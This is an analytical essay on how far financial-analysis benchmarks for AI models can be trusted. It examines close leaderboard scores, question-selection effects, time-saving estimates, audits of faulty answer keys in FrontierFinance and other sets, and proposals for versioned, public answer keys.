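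Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranks Fable 5.2 first on November 19, 2026, followed by Gemini 4 Neon at 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.85%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises Fable 5.2 as setting a new bar in finance, among other fields. The ranking is weak evidence for that claim, because the top 14 models are within 4.4 points of the leader, and a score of 69% would have a margin of error of about four points on a test with as many tasks as the original 537.

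These models differ greatly in price but score nearly the same. Inkling 2 Small, in sixth place, scored 67.54% at 18 cents per task, compared with $4.83 per task for Fable 5.2. The test may therefore be close to saturation, even though a third of the points remain. The models may all fail the same difficult tasks, or they may all lose the same points because of how the tasks are marked.

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive model, ranks only 27th, with 60.75%. It costs $7.98 per task and scored three points below Muse Ember, which costs six cents. The other OpenAI models in the top 38 scored similarly, between 56.8% and 61.8%, although the cheapest costs 12 cents. This suggests that something they share, such as how they use the tools or write their answers, is lowering their scores. Astra's lower score is therefore weak evidence that it knows less finance than Muse Ember.

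### Reasons for a low score

The gap between BigFinanceBench's 58.8% and a score of around 90% on the public datasets does not measure how much those datasets overstate competence, if only because of how BigFinanceBench's questions were selected. Question writers could submit a question only if both Rogo's own agent and at least one of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini failed it. Reviewers then rejected questions that were difficult only because they required many simple lookups.

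Suppose those systems fail a share *f* of the questions that analysts ask. If a newer model answers a share *b* of these correctly, and a share *g* of the rest, its accuracy on all the questions is

(1 − *f*)*g* + *f b*

BigFinanceBench estimates *b* at 44.3% for GPT-5.5's final answers. If *g* is 95%, GPT-5.5 would answer about 85% of analysts' questions correctly when *f* is 20%, but only 54% when *f* is 80%. The same published score could therefore describe a fairly dependable assistant or one that is wrong nearly half the time. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues describe the set as a test of realistic kinds of work, not a sample weighted by how often analysts do each kind.

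The screening may also have distorted the ranking. Question writers removed questions that the American systems could answer, but the rules didn't require them to test Chinese models such as GLM or Qwen. Questions on which Claude is strong and GLM is weak were therefore more likely to be removed than the reverse. On ordinary work, GLM 5.1 may trail Claude by more than the four points in the results.

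Some failures have little to do with accounting. BigFinanceBench allows an agent 50 steps, and Gemini 3 Flash used them all without submitting an answer in 34% of its attempts. Gemma 4 31B ended 83% of its attempts by writing an answer without calling a tool. Both are failures for a user, but a different setup might fix them without teaching the model any finance. In GDPval, instructions to check the formatting and some extra software support raised GPT-5's win rate by five points.

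Several of the companies behind these tests also have something to sell. Rogo benefits if general models look inadequate for financial research, and Kensho's parent company sells financial data. Mateega and colleagues conclude that models need better financial training data, and created some to test the idea. These interests don't invalidate the results. OpenAI's benchmark ranked a competitor's model first, and Rogo has released 50 of its questions with their rubrics, as well as 1,500 records of what the agents did, so outsiders can check part of its work.

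One experiment in GDPval gives cleaner evidence that choosing what to do is part of the difficulty. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions because it struggled to work out the missing context. The tasks were the same, so neither the selection of questions nor the length of the work can explain the drop.

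### Checking time and measured work

Mateega and colleagues doubt that a model can be useful to a financial analyst without performing as well as one. They argue that even 80% accuracy has little practical value, because somebody has to verify every figure, which often takes longer than doing the analysis from scratch.

Patwardhan and colleagues' figures point the other way, at least across all 44 occupations. A professional needed 404 minutes for an average task, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. They assume that the professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task alone if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

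*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the professional's time and *w* the share of attempts that are good enough. For GPT-5, *M* is about 4.5 minutes and *w* is 39%, which gives 360 minutes, a saving of 44. The model saves time only if *w* is above about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have made the work slower.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for Kensho's spreadsheets. Each took about 2.5 hours to grade, and two of GPT-5.4's ten needed rebuilding. An analyst who reviewed GPT-5.4's draft and rebuilt it when necessary would spend about 7 hours per spreadsheet on average, including the model's hour but not repairs to the other eight drafts. Starting from scratch takes 18.3 hours, so the model would save time unless those repairs averaged more than about 14 hours per draft. Repairs might well take several hours each, given the misdirected formulas,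 but 14 seems unlikely.

Both estimates assume that the reviewer catches the errors. GDPval's graders chose the best of several pieces of work, which is quicker than tracing each number to a filing. The formula also leaves out the cost of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses. Experts judged about 3% of the GPT-5 attempts that lost to a human's to be catastrophic. In a $50 billion buyout, one such failure could cost far more than all the hours saved are worth.

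These calculations are based on test results, not measurements of people at work. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't observe professionals using GPT-5 for their own assignments, and Krumdick and colleagues' analysts worked without any model, so neither study shows how many hours a higher FinQA score would save an employer or how many errors it would prevent. Even a field study that found large savings wouldn't show this if every analyst used the same assistant, because there would be no difference in scores to compare. The Qwen3 models would suit a study that compares assistants, since they have similar public scores but very different exam scores. An employer could assign them to analysts at random and record the hours spent and the corrections supervisors made. If the results differed by about as much as the exam scores, the public datasets would be missing something that affects the work.

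## Whether more realistic benchmarks have reliable answer keys

Tasks written by practitioners cover more of an analyst's job than FinQA does, but their answer keys are harder to get right. Two good analysts can disagree about which companies compete with each other or which risks belong in a report. If the key records only one analyst's choices, a model loses marks for making different choices, even well-justified ones.

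### Audits of three benchmarks

A former hedge fund analyst who writes the newsletter The Agentic Analyst has audited the answer keys of three finance benchmarks. The latest audit, from August 2026, covers FrontierFinance, a set of 220 research questions from the software company Samaya. (Kensho's spreadsheet benchmark of the same name is separate.) The analyst competes with Samaya and so had a reason to look for faults, but has published the verdict on every question for others to check.

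| Benchmark | Builder | Keys checked | Faulty keys | Items per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinRetrieval | Daloopa | 500 | 11 (2.2%) | 1 |
| BigFinanceBench, public questions | Rogo | 50 | 6 (12%) | 17 on average |
| FrontierFinance | Samaya | 220 | 163 (74%) | 52 on average |

Each question in *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) asks for a single figure. Most of the wrong keys were copying mistakes, such as swapped digits or a decimal comma read as a decimal point. Primer, a competing company, also disputes some keys in *From 90% to 100%* (2026). For example, the key gives a forecast by the satellite company Planet Labs as −$39 million, but Primer reads the filing as −$36 million. Eleven wrong keys can lower a score by at most 2.2 points, but that is more than the 1.6 points between the top three systems in Daloopa's *The promise and the gap*.

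Ambiguity probably causes more answers to be marked wrong than copying mistakes do, even on questions this simple. Claude Opus 4.5, the best system, got 46 answers wrong, and Daloopa traces 63% of them to confusion over fiscal years. Daloopa's database labels a fiscal year by the year in which it starts, so the year ended March 2023 is listed as 2022. In Daloopa's earlier test of chatbots, *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*, about half of the errors came from interpreting a question in a way that differed from the company's labelling instructions. Some of those interpretations may have been as reasonable as the company's.

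The six faulty BigFinanceBench keys contain analytical errors. In one, carried interest, the fund managers' share of the profits, comes to more than the fund earned. Only 50 of the 928 questions are public, so even if they are typical, the share of faulty keys in the full set could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%.

FrontierFinance's 74% looks far worse, but its keys are also far longer. Each is a rubric, and a single faulty item is enough to make the whole key count as faulty. If a share *p* of items is wrong and the errors fall at random, a key with *k* items has at least one error with probability

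1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At 52 items per key, an error rate of 2.5% per item would leave 73% of keys with at least one error, so Samaya's experts could have been about as accurate per item as Daloopa's. But the errors are not randomly distributed. Three of the keys described below together contain 307 disputed items, which is already 2.7% of the benchmark's 11,543, so the true share must be higher.

### Six kinds of fault

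| Fault | Example from FrontierFinance |
|---|---|
| A fixed list for an open question | The question asks for the "top 10" quantum computing companies without defining "top". The key has one list, which leaves out IonQ and includes Atos, a company then restructuring its debt. |
| An opinion treated as fact | For Norwegian Cruise Line, 191 of 199 items reproduce one analyst's debt model, including its arbitrary assumptions. |
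| Marks for the wrong thing | The question asks for Molson Coors' sales volumes, but 52 of the 53 essential data items are about net sales in dollars. |
| Contradictory items | One item says that higher expected earnings lift the stock index. Another says that earnings growth and stock prices are negatively correlated. |
| Wrong figures | Two makers of cash machines have 27% and 32% of a $25.29 billion market, which implies about $15 billion in revenue. The same key gives their revenues as $2.6 billion each. |
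| Wrong period | A question dated 9 October 2025 asks about Simon Property Group's latest reported quarter. All 64 items use the quarter that ended in March. |

Some of these examples are stronger than others. The market shares might count machines instead of revenue, and share prices can respond differently to expected earnings and to reported growth. The Agentic Analyst calls the Simon Property key two quarters out of date, but the September quarter had ended only nine days earlier, so "one quarter" would be fairer. The Molson Coors key is hard to defend, because someone who looked up the volumes, as asked, would lose nearly every mark.

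Samaya's own paper contains similar problems, so the evidence against its keys doesn't come only from a competitor. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) print one question that compares Booking, Expedia, Airbnb and "other top" online travel agencies. In one essential item, the others are Trip.com and MakeMyTrip because each is worth more than $10 billion, a threshold that isn't in the question. Another essential item gives 2024 as the year Google launched Gemini 1, although Google announced it in December 2023.

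The keys also differ in how much detail they require. Two nearly identical questions ask how the payments company Marqeta makes money, with cut-off dates three days apart. One key has eight items and the other has 44, including 30 from a six-year table that neither question asks for. The same system's scores on the two questions differed by twelve points.

### The blind check

To test the audit for bias, The Agentic Analyst mixed 73 answer keys judged faulty with 20 judged sound and gave them to AI models without saying which was which. One agent argued that a key was defective, another defended it, and a third checked their quotations and decided whether a correct answer would fail. The procedure ran once with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and once with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

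| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a problem, out of 73 flagged keys | 67 | 73 | 67 |
| Would fail a correct answer, out of 73 flagged keys | 54 | 29 | 26 |
| Found a problem, out of 20 controls | – | – | 5 |

Both models found a problem in 92% of the flagged keys but only 25% of the controls, which is good evidence that the flagged keys have more problems than the others. The check is weaker evidence of how serious those problems are, because an agent told to build the strongest case against a list of 52 items will usually find some fault.

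The models disagreed about which faults would make a correct answer fail. Cohen's kappa for these verdicts works out at only 0.23, where 0 means two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. The Agentic Analyst reran 20 cases unchanged, and Claude repeated its verdict in 19 of them but GPT in only 11. A judge that called three keys in four serious at random would repeat itself in about 12, so GPT's count of 54 deserves little weight. Claude's 29 is more repeatable, though Claude could be consistently too lenient. A third model called 39 of 72 serious.

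The Agentic Analyst had separately counted 75 keys as bad enough to fail a correct answer, and the 73 in the check may be mostly the same ones. If so, 13% to 25% of the benchmark's keys are seriously faulty by the models' counts, which no second finance professional has checked. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the 6.9% of answers that Tang and colleagues corrected in FinQA's programming version.

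### Faulty keys and low scores

If wrong answer keys lower systems' scores, scores should be lower in categories where more keys are wrong. The Agentic Analyst found this pattern across Samaya's six question categories for all eleven systems with published scores. For Samaya's own system, the correlation between the share of wrong keys and the score was −0.96. This table adds the share of questions that Samaya rates as hard. Its scores come from Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, whose version of Samaya's system may differ slightly from the audited one.

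| Category | Questions | Faulty keys | Rated hard | Samaya | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings and events | 36 | 44% | 11% | 71.0 | 63.9 |
| Coverage and catalyst monitoring | 27 | 77% across these three | 19% | 57.8 | 49.0 |
| Company research | 32 | same | 9% | 52.8 | 40.5 |
| Sector, industry and macro | 38 | same | 74% | 38.7 | 38.1 |
| Financial data | 70 | 79% | 33% | 55.3 | 55.6 |
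| Screening and discovery | 17 | 100% | 59% | 28.6 | 33.3 |

Difficulty explains much of the same pattern. The share of hard questions in each category correlates at −0.83 with Samaya's scores and −0.62 with Fable 5's. With only six categories, a correlation weaker than about 0.81 could easily be chance. Agreement among the eleven systems adds little evidence, because they answered the same questions and tend to struggle with the same ones. Open-ended screening questions are both hard to answer and hard to write a key for, so faulty keys and low scores would occur together even if the faults lowered no system's score.

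Difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Company research has the fewest hard questions, but Fable 5 scores only 40.5% on it. The difficulty ratings also aren't independent of the keys, because the models that rated the questions were given each rubric. A better test would compare a system's scores on questions with faulty keys and questions with sound keys in the same category. Samaya has released the questions and the grading code, so an outsider could run this test.

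### The builders' side

Samaya, Rogo and Daloopa don't seem to have replied publicly to the audits. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues concede that two analysts can give different but equally valid answers to screening questions, and that the answer closer to the rubric may score higher. They argue that this evens out over many questions.

Samaya's experts wrote over 4,500 questions with rubrics, released 220 and kept the rest, partly for internal development. If Samaya has used the unreleased questions to improve its system, the system may have learned what those experts prefer in an answer. Averaging scores would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't remove that advantage.

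Samaya has a better defence against another of the audit's criticisms. The Agentic Analyst objects that the released software has every model answer as if it were 1 March 2026, even when the question dates from before the 2024 US election. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues write that they gave each system the question's own date, and their printed instructions have a blank for it, so the released software may differ from what they ran. Either way, the models could search the live web and find out what happened after the question's date. Samaya's system also uses that date as a cut-off when searching its own document index, so hindsight probably helps its competitors at least as much.

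In Samaya's launch post, *frontier finance*, Samaya's system scored 50.8% and Fable 5 scored 49.2%. The Agentic Analyst rightly objects that a single run of each system can't establish a lead as small as 1.6 points. In the paper, Samaya's system scores 52.9%, or 56.0% at a higher effort setting, which makes the lead more convincing but doesn't address the complaints about the answer keys. Samaya now advertises an older version of its system as "on par with" the newer Fable 5.1.

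### Calculation errors without arithmetic

A benchmark can also mark answers correctly but misclassify the mistakes. One task in the FinReason Cup, a 2026 competition, uses filings in XBRL, a format that attaches a machine-readable label to each number. The system must return both the figure the company reported and the figure the rest of the filing implies. A wrong reported figure counts as an extraction error. If only the implied figure is wrong, it counts as a calculation error.

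Beskorovainyi (2026), who finished joint 15th of 23 in the competition, says in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* that most of the winners' "calculation errors" involved no arithmetic. One of the three rules behind the questions flags negative figures that should be positive. The correct answer is the reported figure with its sign reversed, as it was in all 110 practice questions based on that rule. A system that gets such a question wrong has chosen the wrong figure or applied the wrong rule.

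The organisers published enough totals to work out a minimum:

calculation errors without arithmetic ≥ errors on the sign rule − (extraction errors + format errors)

One joint winner made 14 errors on the sign rule and only three extraction or format errors in the whole test. Even if all three were on the sign rule, at least 11 of its 12 calculation errors must have been on that rule too. The minimum for the other joint winner is 12 of 13, so the sign rule accounts for at least 23 of their 25 calculation errors, or 92%. This assumes that the hidden test questions follow the same pattern as the practice ones. The result is also weaker lower down the ranking, where the minimum is at least half of the calculation errors for only nine of the 23 entries.

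The winners' accuracy scores are unaffected, since those answers were wrong whatever the label. But a developer who worked on the system's arithmetic because of the error rates would be fixing the wrong problem. Beskorovainyi suggests an additional score for the implied figure, limited to cases where the reported figure is right.

The competition's answer keys are also sometimes too narrow. A program generates them, which rules out typing errors, but Beskorovainyi found 31 of 680 development questions where several figures in the filing fitted the question and the key accepted only one.

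### Benchmarks with smaller corrections

A benchmark can cover more companies and languages without such unreliable keys. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced MultiFinGround, which uses reports from 90 companies in English, French and Greek. In its main tasks, a model identifies the accounting concept that a set of figures expresses, or finds every figure that expresses a given concept. The keys come from labels the companies attached to their own numbers.

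Two finance experts independently reviewed a tenth of the questions. They corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% in another, and judged 5.1% of the wrong options in the multiple-choice task to be ambiguous. On the reviewed questions, the corrections changed the scores of the eight main models by at most 1.4 points. Changes that small hardly affect the main finding, that models recognised the right concept at least 97% of the time but then missed a relevant figure in 27% to 42% of those cases. They could matter when ranking the eight models on recognition alone, where the models are only 2.1 points apart. Qian and colleagues caution that the review doesn't show that the unreviewed nine tenths of the questions are reliable.

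MultiFinGround's questions have definite answers, which makes them easier to check than Samaya's. The questions in *FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) are more open. One asks whether a fall in Nvidia's shares in July 2025 was a buying opportunity. The shares hadn't fallen, but three of four leading models accepted the premise and recommended buying. So even an open question can contain a claim that is plainly right or wrong.

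A finance expert reviewed every question in the 400-question subset that Agrawal and colleagues use for their main results. One expert's review can't show how many faults a second expert would have found. The other 1,000 questions had only a human check for catastrophic failures. The model judge scores each answer for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, using the expert's chosen indicators as a guide to the evidence rather than a compulsory checklist. This is sensible for judgement questions because it leaves room for a different but well-supported argument.

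### Safeguards for answer keys

Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee reliable answer keys. Rogo's 12 reviewers and Samaya's two expert panels still missed serious mistakes. Samaya's second panel checked whether each item could be marked as satisfied or not, which doesn't establish whether every good answer would satisfy it. A second analyst who answered the question before seeing the key would be more likely to notice that another answer was possible.

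Some questions may need several reference answers. *AI "Errors"* (O'Donovan, 2026) discusses a study that compares AI agents' research with that of 164 independent human teams and treats systematic departures from the human results as errors. O'Donovan points out that without a known right answer, it is hard to tell an error from a vague specification. Hiring 164 teams for every benchmark question is impractical, but even two or three independent answers would show which questions are matters of opinion.

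Outsiders could find these faults only because the builders had published their answer keys. Vals AI describes its Finance Agent v2 as having 927 expert-reviewed questions, but Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues count only 27 that are public. Keeping the rest private prevents model developers from training on them, but it also means outsiders can't check how many of the answers are wrong. Samaya's benchmark may look worse than Vals AI's partly because Samaya released all 220 of its keys.

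Corrections should come with a version number, so that readers know which answer key a score depends on. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in June 2026 the research group Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with 135 of the original 350 problems corrected and 12 removed. These changes affected 42% of the problems, which shows that keys to hard questions can be unreliable even in mathematics, where an answer is much less open to dispute than an opinion about a company.

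Repeat runs address variation in a model's answers between attempts, not errors in the answer key. Artificial Analysis gives models five attempts at each of 80 analyst tasks and counts a task as solved only if all five succeed. A model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would solve about 59% of tasks under this rule if its attempts were independent. But if the key is wrong, a model can fail a task even if it gives the right answer on all five attempts.
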